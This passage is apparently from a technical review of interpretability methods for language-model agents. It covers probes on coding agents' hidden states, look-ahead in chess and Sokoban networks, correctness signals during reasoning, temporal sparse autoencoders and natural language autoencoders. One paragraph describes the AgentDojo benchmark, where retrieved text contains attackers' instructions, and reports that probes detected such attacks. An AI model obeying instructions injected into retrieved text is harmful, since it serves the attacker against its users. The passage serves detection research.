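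The alternative is to store the text and compute the hidden states later. At 4 bytes per token, storing the same run takes 144 kB. Because the weights stay fixed, running the model once over the finished text reproduces the states, apart from small rounding differences. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did this using the exact token IDs that the model had originally read, because rebuilding the prompt from a readable transcript can produce slightly different tokens. Replaying long runs takes a lot of memory, and for one model they had to leave out runs longer than 16,000 tokens. They didn't shorten those runs instead, because the part they kept would then have depended on the final length. Replaying also requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot do it for a closed model.

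### Training the probe

The standard probe is logistic regression. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state *h* and converts it into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The vector *w* has one weight for each number in the hidden state, and *b* is a constant. If the sum comes to 0, the probability is 0.5, and if it comes to 1.1, the probability is about 0.75. Training chooses *w* and *b* to minimise

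−(1/*N*) Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + λ‖*w*‖²

over *N* labelled examples, where *y* is 1 if the property holds and 0 if it does not. The first term is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less likely to latch onto accidents of the training data. Researchers keep the probe this simple on purpose. A more powerful classifier might work out the property for itself from raw material in the hidden state, and its success would then reveal less about what the model had computed.

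To ask about the future, the researcher changes only the label. If the model writes token *t* during step *s*, the probe for *k* steps ahead is

*p*(*y*ₛ₊ₖ = 1) = σ(*w*ₖ · *h*ₜ + *b*ₖ)

with separate weights for each *k*. Setting *k* to 0 gives the probe for the present.

Before training, the researcher divides the data into parts for fitting the probe, choosing its settings and testing it. All runs of the same task have to go into the same part. Otherwise the probe can learn to identify a task from the training runs and predict how attempts at it usually end. Because vectors from the same task are related, millions of vectors from 500 tasks are closer to 500 independent examples than to millions.

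### A coding agent's program, read from its hidden states

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) applied this procedure to two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Both have 40 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks whose tasks require changes to real software projects: SWE-bench Verified, with 500 Python tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro, with 731 tasks in several programming languages. Each model attempted each task up to ten times, for a total of 22,714 runs. The median run had 52 steps and 36,000 tokens, but only two edits.

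After every edit, the researchers evaluated the program for four properties, and the resulting labels applied until the next edit. They treated the original program as an edit made before the run, so every token had a label. They recorded layers 1, 11, 21, 31 and 40 at every fifth token the model wrote, which gave 22.4 million vectors. The table shows the AUC at the best of the five layers.

| Property | Label is 1 if | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
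|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | the program parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Full correctness | it passes the benchmark's tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Partial correctness | fewer tests fail than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Regression | a test that passed at the start now fails | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored about 0.50. For the three properties that depend on tests, the signal was usually weakest at layer 1, strongest at layer 21 or 31, and somewhat weaker again at layer 40. For example, the score for full correctness for Qwen on SWE-bench Verified went from 0.65 at layer 1 to 0.83 at layer 31 and 0.75 at layer 40. Silva and colleagues suggest that the last layers replace abstract information with whatever helps predict the next token. Recording only the final layer would have missed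 part of the signal, which is a practical reason to record several.

The researchers also tested each benchmark's probes on the other benchmark without retraining. For full correctness, Qwen's probes reached 0.77 on Pro and 0.78 on Verified, about 0.05 to 0.07 below probes trained on the benchmark being tested. Laguna's fell to 0.64–0.67.

Well-formedness did not transfer at all. The researchers attribute this to the different share of positive labels in the two benchmarks, which is more than 92% on Verified, because these models rarely write Python that fails to parse, but only a little over half on Pro. The layer-by-layer results suggest another problem. On Pro, Laguna's well-formedness probe already scored 0.76 at layer 1, where the network has done almost no processing, and only 0.78 at its best layer. A probe could do this by recognising the programming language, if programs in some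 languages fail to compile much more often than in others. Such a probe would be useless on Verified, where all the code is in Python.

The other three properties raise a similar worry. Their labels are always 0 before the first edit, because the program is still the original, which can't have fewer failing tests than itself or have broken any, and tasks in these benchmarks start from code that fails some of the tests. A probe could therefore beat chance, and transfer between benchmarks, just by detecting whether the agent had started editing. Silva and colleagues could test this by scoring only the tokens after the first edit.

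### Do the probes predict future edits?

The study claims that the hidden states contain information about programs the agent has not yet written. For Laguna, the researchers trained probes for every horizon they considered, from 0 to 50 steps ahead. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUC for full correctness fell from about 0.77 at the present step to 0.55 at 25 steps ahead, and levelled off at about 0.52. On Pro, it fell from 0.82 to 0.65 and levelled off at about 0.60. Silva and colleagues conclude that the agents have a "latent programming horizon" of roughly 25 steps.

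Accuracy at predicting future labels is hard to interpret because a label stays the same until the next edit, and edits are rare. Suppose a run has 52 steps, with edits at steps 20 and 30. For a prediction five steps ahead, there are 47 usable steps, and at 37 of them no edit comes in between. At those 37 steps the future label is the same as the present one, so a probe that reads only the present state will be right equally often for both.

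In this example, at least one edit comes between every usable step and the step 25 ahead of it. However, edits often leave the test result unchanged, and many runs have long stretches without any. About 40% of Laguna's runs on Verified had at most one edit. If the probes read only the present state, the curve would probably have the shape the study found. It would start high, fall as more edits intervened, and flatten out above 0.5 because some labels never change.

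Position in the run could also help. To compare all horizons on the same tokens, the researchers left out the last 50 steps of every run. A run of 55 steps, about the median for Laguna, therefore contributes only its first five, when the agent has often not edited anything yet. Whether the program will be correct 25 steps later then depends partly on how soon the agent starts editing, which depends on how far along it is. Hidden states do carry that information. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that linear probes could read how much of a chain of thought was complete, although less well on long ones.

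A quick first check would be to score the unchanged probe for the current step against the labels *k* steps later. If a probe trained for *k* steps ahead does no better, there is no reason to claim a predictive horizon.

The decisive comparison would use only moments when the program currently fails its tests and the agent will edit it at least once in the next *k* steps. The present label is 0 at all of these moments, so reading it cannot help the probe tell them apart. The comparison would test whether the probe gives higher scores to moments that lead to a passing program than to moments that lead to another failing one. To rule out the other explanations, the moments compared should come from runs of the same task, at about the same step and after the same number of edits. Silva and colleagues do not report this comparison.

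Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues come closest to it, using the runs on SWE-bench Verified from the same study. They trained probes on the hidden state after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10 to predict whether the run would eventually succeed. When they compared successful and failed runs of the same task, the AUC averaged 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. Scores across different tasks were higher, but three numbers describing the length of the run so far did better than the best probe there, by 0.03 to 0.09. (How hard the task is can explain such scores, a problem that any check of a tracked signal has to deal with.)

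This result is evidence against a strong early signal, but it doesn't rule out a weak one. For Laguna, the researchers had 142 tasks with both successes and failures, enough to reliably detect an AUC of about 0.55 but not 0.53. They also predicted the final outcome of the run, not the result of an edit a fixed number of steps ahead, and didn't look past turn 10. The hidden state might well be more informative at turn 30 if the agent has read the relevant files and found the bug by then.

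Even then, it would be unclear what the probe had found. A state that represents "the bug is in this function" predicts that the model will later write a passing program, even though the state doesn't represent that program. Before calling the state a plan, we would want evidence that the model's later actions depend on it. Researchers have shown such dependence most clearly in networks that play games.

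### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally also searches through possible continuations, but the researchers used the network alone. It is a transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a language model treats a token, with a separate hidden state for each. They collected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not, and asked whether the network represented the "third move", the player's own next move after the opponent's reply.

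They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the best move was different. They then ran the network on the original board and replaced the hidden state at one square with the state from the altered board. At layer 10, replacing the state at the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square on each board, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, gave an average reduction of only 0.55.

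One attention head passed information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. When the researchers set this connection, one of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

They trained a probe only after these interventions. It predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. This result alone would show only that the network contained the information, but together with the patching results it makes a good case that the network uses information about a future move to choose the current one.

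The puzzles all required looking ahead, and the network solved them, so the result does not mean that it looks ahead in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network looks ahead up to seven moves and considers more than one line of play, but that this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses on puzzles the network gets wrong and concludes that learned priors can override the look-ahead.

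All of this happens within one forward pass on one board. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) came closer to tracking a run in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They studied a small network that carries its hidden state from one move to the next as it plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Under their proposed test, the network has a plan only if a simple probe can predict its future actions from the hidden state, and changing that state so that the probe predicts different actions also changes what the network does.

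Their best probe predicted, for each square of the grid, in which direction the network would push a box from there. It got at least 90% of these moves right 50 steps in advance. To test the second part, the researchers made the smallest change to the hidden state that would raise the probe's score for some other direction to a chosen level α:

*h*′ = *h* + max(0, α − *p* · *h*) × *p* / ‖*p*‖²

Here *p* is the probe's weight vector for that direction. They did the same with probes for other properties. In the table, F1 is an accuracy score out of 100 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

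| What the probe predicts | F1 | Interventions that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the player will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target will be filled next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The success rate for box directions rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted success with any direction that did not obviously make the puzzle unsolvable. In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the plan to particular parts of the hidden state. The network extends the plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

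The third row of the table matters most for the coding study. That probe predicted reasonably well which box the player would push next, but changing the hidden state along its direction almost never changed what the network did. Such a probe cannot be distinguished from the one for box directions by prediction score alone. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their probes do not show whether the agent uses the information, and they leave steering for future work.

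There is also less reason to expect long plans in a coding agent. In Sokoban, the whole puzzle is visible and each push has a predictable result, so a network can work out 50 moves in advance. A coding agent's actions 25 steps ahead will depend on the contents of files it has not opened and the results of tests it has not run.

Language models sometimes look ahead, as experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhyming couplets showed. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) ran a similar experiment on three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, a probe on the hidden state at the end of the first line could often read the word that would later end the second. Ma and Rui then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line took the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it almost never did, because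 those models still used the last word of the first line directly. The probes on those two models had read information that had almost no effect on the rhyme.

On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports no stable signal about long-range planning from probes for future tokens and hidden states. These results suggest that detailed plans are the exception, but they are compatible with the coding study, because whether a program will pass its tests is a much coarser question than which words will follow.

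### Reading correctness during a chain of thought

Many researchers have tried to predict, while a model is still reasoning, whether its answer will be correct. Afzal and colleagues gave mathematics problems to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and trained a small neural network to make this prediction from the models' hidden states, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the network was right 60 to 76% of the time. BERT, an older language model trained to make the same prediction from the text, was right 54 to 69% of the time.

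Waiting for more of the reasoning improved accuracy in some cases but not others. For Llama on one set of algebra problems, accuracy rose from 60% before the reasoning started to 69% at its end. On olympiad problems, it was about 76% at both points.

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained logistic probes to predict the outcome as Qwen3-8B worked through 1,500 problems, half of them easy and half hard. After four tokens of reasoning, the probes' AUC was 0.84. Next-token uncertainty and text length gave an AUC of at most 0.59 at eight tokens. The probes' AUC declined later in the reasoning, which David attributes to selection. Easy problems finish early, so only 566 problems were left by token 512, most of them hard.

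After only four tokens of reasoning, the probe may have been detecting how hard the problem was. Qwen solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones, so recognising a hard problem already helps predict failure. The AUC after four tokens was 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group. Both are lower than 0.84, and problems within each group still vary in difficulty. David also stopped every solution at 512 tokens. If unfinished solutions counted as wrong, the probe may partly have predicted which problems need a long answer.

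Neither study can separate a hard problem from a bad attempt, because each had only one solution per problem, generated by always taking the model's most likely next token. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) rebuilt this kind of early probe on public data with several attempts at each problem. Across all problems, the probe's AUC after four tokens was 0.849, almost the same as David's. Between right and wrong attempts at the same problem, its AUC was 0.496, and it was no better than chance at any of the ten points Bulut tested.

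Other work has found a signal of correctness within the attempt itself. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that pass each token through the same layers several times. After 48 tokens, before the model had stated any answer, hidden states predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.758, against 0.515 for surface features of the text. Adding features of the question to the comparison removed most of the advantage across questions, but the hidden states still helped distinguish between two answers to the same question. The signal is also easier to find late in the reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* found that it was strongest just before the model wrote an intermediate answer. By then, the probe may be assessing a nearly finished calculation rather than predicting how it will turn out.

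*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared attempts at the same problem and also tested interventions. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the first step of reasoning predicted errors with an AUC of 0.79, while a classifier using that step's text reached 0.59. The sample was small, and the probe's true AUC could be between 0.63 and 0.84. On 18 problems that the model solved in some attempts but not others, the average error score was 0.48 for complete solutions that were wrong and 0.28 for those that were correct.

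Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to make the model reason better. Subtracting the probe's direction from the hidden states raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Choosing the solution with the lowest error score worked less well than taking the most common answer, and asking the model to try again made its performance slightly worse. When they mixed the hidden states equally with those from a correct solution, the 3B model's accuracy fell to zero. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal.

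The evidence supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Blending two sets of hidden states ruined the model's output altogether, so the experiment cannot show what role the error signal plays in normal reasoning. The steering results are more informative, but they show only that removing the signal does not repair the answer. Such a signal might, for example, affect whether a model checks its work, which someone measuring only final accuracy could easily miss.

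## Extracting features that last beyond one token

When nobody knows what went wrong in a run, there is no property to train a probe on, but an SAE can still supply a list of features to follow. However, *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) reports that many SAE features respond to something small and local, such as the word "The" at the start of a sentence. Such features can't be used to follow a task of 30,000 tokens. Three recent methods change how SAEs are trained so that some features last longer.

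### What an ordinary SAE assumes

Over *n* tokens, the squared error and sparsity penalty that an SAE minimises add up to

Σₜ ‖*h*ₜ − *D f*ₜ‖² + β Σₜ *R*(*f*ₜ)

Here *h*ₜ and *f*ₜ are the hidden state and the list of feature activations at token *t*, *D* is the table of feature directions, and β sets the strength of the penalty *R*.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, read this formula as a statistical model. Suppose that a random process picks the activations, which then produce a hidden state with some noise added. By Bayes' rule, the most probable activations are those that minimise −log *P*(*h* | *f*) − log *P*(*f*). If the noise follows a bell curve, the first term is the squared error, apart from constants. The second term then has to be the penalty, which means that

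*P*(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ) ∝ e^(−β*R*(*f*₁)) × e^(−β*R*(*f*₂)) × … × e^(−β*R*(*f*ₙ))

This is a product with one factor per token, so the model treats the activations at each token as independent of all the others. A cosmology feature that has been active for the last forty tokens is therefore no more likely to be active at the next token than at a random one. Every factor is also the same function, so the expected number of active features stays constant throughout a text.

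An ordinary SAE can still find a lasting feature. Attention has already brought earlier context into each hidden state, and the SAE will keep activating the same feature if that reduces the error, but its training objective doesn't reward consistency across tokens. Many SAEs also replace the penalty with a fixed limit, such as 20 active features per token, so features for the subject of a passage compete at every token with those for the current word. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the limit is no larger than the number of independent ways in which nearby hidden states can vary, an accurate SAE must sometimes assign different sets of features to two almost identical states. A feature could therefore drop to zero in a plot of a run even though the model's state had barely changed.

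### How hidden states depend on context

To check the assumption, Lubana and colleagues recorded hidden states from two language models reading the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, papers and code. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the states at each position, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary. This dimension rose steadily with position, but stayed almost constant for artificial data whose statistics do not change over time. The estimate counts concepts only indirectly, because it measures how states vary across texts rather than what is active in any one text.

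The correlation between two hidden states depended on their positions in the text as well as the distance between them. A weighted combination of the previous 500 hidden states could explain up to 80% of the variance of the current one. The independence assumption is therefore false for these models. How much harm the assumption does depends on whether a method without it finds anything better.

### Temporal Feature Analysis

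Lubana and colleagues' own method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each hidden state into a part that the context can supply and a part that is new:

1. Compute a provisional activation for every feature at every token, *v*ₜ = ReLU(*D*ᵀ*h*ₜ), where ReLU sets negative values to zero.
2. Use an attention layer to compare *v*ₜ with the provisional activations at earlier tokens and take a weighted average of the earlier ones. The result, *p*ₜ, is the predictable part, and it can contain any number of active features.
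3. Subtract what the predictable part explains, leaving *r*ₜ = *h*ₜ − *D p*ₜ.
4. Apply an ordinary SAE to the remainder, keeping only the few largest entries of *D*ᵀ*r*ₜ. These are the new part, *q*ₜ.

Training minimises the error of *D*(*p*ₜ + *q*ₜ) plus a sparsity penalty on *q*ₜ alone. The independence assumption therefore applies only to the new part, *q*ₜ, and Lubana and colleagues concede that it may be wrong there too. Calling *p*ₜ "predictable" is a slight overstatement, because the current hidden state helps to choose the weights in step 2. The method finds what the current state has in common with earlier ones, which is easier than predicting the current state from them alone.

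On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, the method reconstructed hidden states about as well as ordinary SAEs. It explained 73% of the variance on stories, 79% on web text and 75% on code, against 72%, 79% and 75% for the best ordinary SAE. The predictable part behaves like a slowly changing background. It accounted for about three quarters or more of the reconstruction's size but explained only 11 to 17% of the variance by itself.

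The predictable part follows the structure of a text well. Lubana and colleagues separated the slow and fast changes in the hidden states and compared each with the activations. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow changes and 0.18 with the fast ones, while ordinary SAEs scored about 0.36 and 0.54. In 50 synthetic stories with marked events, the predictable parts at two tokens were much more alike if both tokens belonged to the same event. Ordinary SAEs hardly showed this pattern.

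This is a promising way to find the boundaries between phases in a run, but it is much less useful for naming the phases. Thousands of features can be active in the predictable part at once. Training can also fail, leaving the predictable part unused and the new part dominant. This happened often on Llama models until the researchers changed the sparsity rule. The predictable part also did not dominate in a layer about 81% of the way through the network.

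(In the version published at the ICLR conference, Lubana and colleagues (2026) call their method "Temporal SAE". Bhalla and colleagues gave the same name to a different method, and later comparisons use it for theirs.)

### Temporal SAEs

Bhalla and colleagues start from an assumption about language: meaning stays roughly constant from one token to the next, while grammar and wording change quickly. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for high-level features. Training asks these to reconstruct the hidden state as well as they can by themselves, and asks the whole dictionary to reconstruct it fully. A further term pushes the high-level features to agree at neighbouring tokens:

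−(1/*N*) Σᵢ log [ exp *s*(*z*ᵢ, *z*′ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp *s*(*z*ᵢ, *z*′ⱼ) ]

Each training batch contains *N* pairs of neighbouring tokens from different texts. *z*ᵢ is the list of high-level activations at the later token of pair *i*, *z*′ᵢ is the list at the earlier token, and *s* is the cosine of the angle between two lists. The term is small when each token's activations are more similar to its neighbour's than to those of tokens from other texts. A symmetric term makes the same comparison in the other direction. Comparing with other texts is meant to stop the features from becoming constant, since constant features would match perfectly between neighbours but carry no information.

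Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on the Pile for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Their reconstructions explained 94% of the variance for Pythia and 75% for Gemma, about one percentage point less than those of BatchTopK, an ordinary SAE that keeps an average of 20 features per token. Simple classifiers predicted a question's subject, and which question a token came from, much better using Temporal SAE features than ordinary ones. They predicted parts of speech almost as well with Temporal SAE features as with ordinary ones.

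The high-level features were also smoother. Bhalla and colleagues measure this by taking each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the hidden state, and averaging over features, so lower scores mean smoother features. On Gemma-2-2B, the high-level features scored 0.10, the low-level features 0.15 and the BatchTopK features 0.13. The Temporal SAE's average over all its features was also 0.13, so the method separated smoother features from less smooth ones without making the dictionary smoother overall.

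### Persistent SAEs

Deciding in advance that 20% of features should be slow is arbitrary. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, instead give every feature *j* a memory and let training decide how long it lasts:

*m*ⱼ(*t*) = λⱼ *m*ⱼ(*t* − 1) + (1 − λⱼ) *f*ⱼ(*t*)

The activation *f*ⱼ(*t*) comes from an ordinary sparse encoder whose only input is the current hidden state. The memory *m*ⱼ is a running average of these activations, and the SAE reconstructs the hidden state from the memories. Although no term in the objective rewards smoothness, training raises λⱼ when carrying the feature forward reduces the reconstruction error and lowers λⱼ when it doesn't.

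Once a feature stops firing, its memory halves every ln 0.5 / ln λ tokens, where λ is the fraction it keeps at each token. This half-life is about 7 tokens when λ is 0.9 and about 69 when λ is 0.99. Most learned values are far lower. In Pythia-160M the median is about 0.13 and the 95th percentile about 0.44, so at least 95% of features lose more than half their memory at each token. Values rise with model size, but the 95th percentile in Pythia-12B is only 0.62, a half-life of about 1.5 tokens. The slowest-fading example that Luo and colleagues print for Gemma-2-2B, a feature for cosmology, has a λ of 0.918 and a half-life of 8 tokens.

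Agents work on a much longer scale. A typical step in the coding study took about 700 tokens. Even at the highest λ the method allows, 0.999, a feature would lose half its memory in 693 tokens, or about one step. The published features would lose practically all of theirs in that time.

Luo and colleagues also retrained the other methods under the same conditions, with 16,384 features and about 500 million tokens each. These are their results for Gemma-2-2B:

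| Method | Variance explained | Same, using only the 20 largest activations | Explanation score | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE (BatchTopK) | 0.729 | 0.717 | 0.87 | 75.5 |
| Temporal SAE | 0.702 | 0.681 | 0.86 | 75.5 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 0.623 | 0.294 | 0.78 | 1,112 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.725 | 0.689 | 0.89 | 75.5 |

The explanation score measures how well a language model can predict where a feature fires from its own description of the feature. The table gives the score of each method's best group of features.

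Temporal Feature Analysis does much worse here than in its original tests, which may be partly because it was trained on twice as many tokens there. The Persistent SAE nearly matches the ordinary SAE, but it uses about 560 non-zero memories for its reconstruction at each token. When limited to the 20 largest, it falls about 3 points behind. Its explanation score of 0.89 is for the fastest half of its features. The slowest 1%, which are the ones a researcher would want to track, score 0.79.

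These slow features carry information about context. Luo and colleagues joined passages on different subjects and trained probes to identify the current subject. With only the slowest 1% of features, the probe's AUC was 0.80, against 0.56 for a random 1%. This helps someone without labels who wants a short list of features to inspect. With the whole dictionary, the cruder method of averaging all of an ordinary SAE's activations over time, with a λ of 0.9, gave an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the Persistent SAE. Averaging ruins the reconstruction, but that matters little to a researcher who only wants to follow the subject.

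### Is the smoothness in the model or in the method?

Some of the persistence of features across tokens comes from the model itself. Luo and colleagues used ordinary SAEs, whose training ignores token order, to measure how strongly later hidden states still pointed in a feature's direction after it had fired. In normal documents, this alignment fell roughly as the distance to the power −0.32. In a control text made of sentences from different documents, the power was about −0.9. At these rates, the alignment after 64 tokens is about 26% of its value after one token in normal documents, and about 2% in the control.

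The control suggests that the persistence comes largely from documents that stay on one subject. An agent's run, which alternates between the model's reasoning, error messages and file contents, may fall between the control and those documents. The curve's shape is also a problem for Persistent SAEs. A power law drops quickly and then levels off, but a memory with a fixed λ shrinks by the same proportion at every token, so no single λ can fit both the quick drop and the long tail.

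In the Persistent SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the slow features' activations vary more from token to token than those of ordinary SAE features (0.26 against 0.14 on the smoothness measure, where lower is smoother). Only the slow features' memories are smooth, at 0.03, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly by construction. In Temporal SAEs, what counts as high-level depends on which tokens are compared during training. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random one from the preceding 25 or so, instead of its immediate neighbour, probes became 11 percentage points better at identifying which question a token came from and 10 points worse at identifying its part of speech.

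Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, doubt that smoothness is the right goal. They observe that features for concepts often fire at scattered positions. A concept can matter throughout a passage even though its feature fires only occasionally, so a method that rewards agreement between neighbouring positions might miss it.

Smooth features can also depend heavily on particular words. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for features in Qwen3.5-9B that detect backtracking, where a text abandons one plan for another. They rewrote the test passages to remove cues such as "wait" but keep the change of plan. Features from the Temporal SAE and from an ordinary SAE each detected under 5% of the rewritten passages. Features from an SAE trained on the average hidden state of a chunk of text, from 32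 to 512 tokens long, detected 66%. This is a strong reason to average over a span before extracting features when tracking how an agent revises its plans.

Der and colleagues do this for each turn of a conversation. Their SAE reconstructs a turn's average hidden state with an error of 0.097, where always predicting zero would score 1. At individual tokens its error is 1.8, so it is useless for locating when something happened. A language model judge picked the right turn out of ten 95% of the time from ordinary features and 74% of the time from turn-averaged features, but it chose the turn-averaged features as the fuller description of the turn.

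### When a tool result arrives

A tool result can change the subject completely from one token to the next, but the memories in a Persistent SAE adjust slowly. The memory of an old feature fades at its fixed rate, and the memory of a new one that fires steadily reaches only 1 − λⁿ of full strength after *n* tokens. If λ is 0.99, both are at half strength 69 tokens after the change. Someone who looked only at the memories would date the change too late. The activations at each token don't lag, so they show the timing more accurately.

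A Temporal SAE's encoder reads only the current hidden state. Yet when Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts, some features kept firing after the subject had changed. They suggest that the model itself retained information about the earlier context. If so, process tracking ought to detect this kind of persistence, for example when an agent still represents its first guess about a bug while reading a test result. But training also rewarded the encoder for giving neighbouring tokens similar activations, which could produce the same effect. Running an ordinary SAE over the same tokens would help to distinguish the two explanations.

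One solution is to weaken the smoothness penalty where the input changes abruptly. *TSAE* (2026) does this for time-series forecasting models by making the penalty depend on how similar neighbouring pieces of the raw data are. This should be easier with agents, because the software that runs them records exactly where each tool result begins. Training could leave out token pairs that span that boundary.

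### Dictionaries for agents

All three methods learned their dictionaries from the Pile, which dates from 2020 and so contains no runs by today's agents. Lubana and colleagues applied theirs to the chat version of Gemma-2-2B without retraining, and the predictable part still separated the user's words from the assistant's. But Aghzal and colleagues could not explain their web agent's errors with an SAE trained on text.

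Luo and colleagues used recorded runs from AgentDojo to test the dictionary they had trained on the Pile. In this benchmark, some of the text agents retrieve contains an attacker's instructions. They ran the transcripts through Gemma-2-2B and trained probes to recognise attacks from the model's features at the last token of the retrieved text. Without retraining, probes on slow features still detected some signal up to 350 tokens later, while the accuracy of probes on fast features and ordinary SAE features fell towards chance.

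Memory alone can't explain this. Even with a λ of 0.99, only 3% of the original activation would remain after 350 tokens, so the slow features probably fired again in between. The experiment shows that a text-trained dictionary can preserve information relevant to an agent's run, but it doesn't show what the agent represented, because a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, produced the runs.

Other researchers have put agent data into the training set. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes SAEs trained on 200 million tokens of chats and synthetic tool-use conversations. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses a robot control network's own recorded episodes, including failed ones. Failures are worth including because a dictionary is unlikely to contain a feature for a situation missing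 from its training data.

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) goes further and trains its SAE only on the tokens at which an agent chooses an action. It also adds a term to the training objective that rewards features for predicting the agent's scores for the possible actions. This should make the features more relevant to behaviour, but their success at predicting actions is no longer evidence that the SAE discovered anything, because they were trained to do it. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) avoids this circularity by identifying key moments in a robot's movements without using the SAE, then using those moments to choose candidate features. Edits and test results could serve as the key moments for a coding agent.

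To measure how much agent data helps, researchers could train two dictionaries of the same size on the same number of tokens, one on ordinary text and one on agent runs, and compare them on tasks excluded from both training sets. Using even the better dictionary would rest on the assumption that each direction keeps a single meaning throughout a run, which needs a separate check. Training takes a modest amount of compute. Der and colleagues trained their turn-averaged SAE on about 1.6 million turns in an hour and a half on four H100 chips. The coding study's runs would supply more than a million steps to average in the same way.

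## Translating successive hidden states into words

Even with a good dictionary of features, a researcher has a list of activations to read at every token and a label to check for each one. Other methods translate a hidden state directly into words or sentences, so that someone can read a run as a series of notes. But a fluent note can be wrong, and there is no ground-truth description of the hidden state to check it against.

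### The logit lens and LatentQA

The logit lens applies the unembedding, the fixed matrix that produces the scores for the next token, to hidden states from earlier layers and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Aghzal and colleagues used a similar readout to track how their web agent converged on words like "Search". The method takes very little computation, but it assumes that every layer encodes information the way the last one does, and in early layers it often returns meaningless fragments.

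LatentQA, from Pan and colleagues, trains a language model to answer questions about a hidden state. The training examples come from conversations in which an earlier instruction determines the right answer. For instance, if a user has asked the assistant for a paradox about quantum mechanics, a question about how the assistant engages the user has a known answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained readers on these data and found two problems. Simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered scores by about 10%, and the readers produced confident but made-up accounts based on whatever the question supplied. When asked about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one reader produced an unfounded rationale about memorable brand names.

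### How a natural language autoencoder works

The same paper's main method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), needs neither questions nor known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an NLA, like an SAE, rewrites a hidden state and then rebuilds the state from the rewritten version, but it uses ordinary English instead of dictionary features that need labels afterwards.

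An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser *V*, receives a prompt asking for a description, with the hidden state *h* inserted where the vector for one token would normally go. It writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor *R*, sees only the description and has to produce the original hidden state. Training minimises the average of

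‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

over many hidden states and the descriptions that *V* writes for them. It proceeds as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarises what a model would have to keep in mind to predict the next words. The researchers fine-tune *V* to write these summaries from the hidden states, and *R* to produce the hidden states from the summaries.
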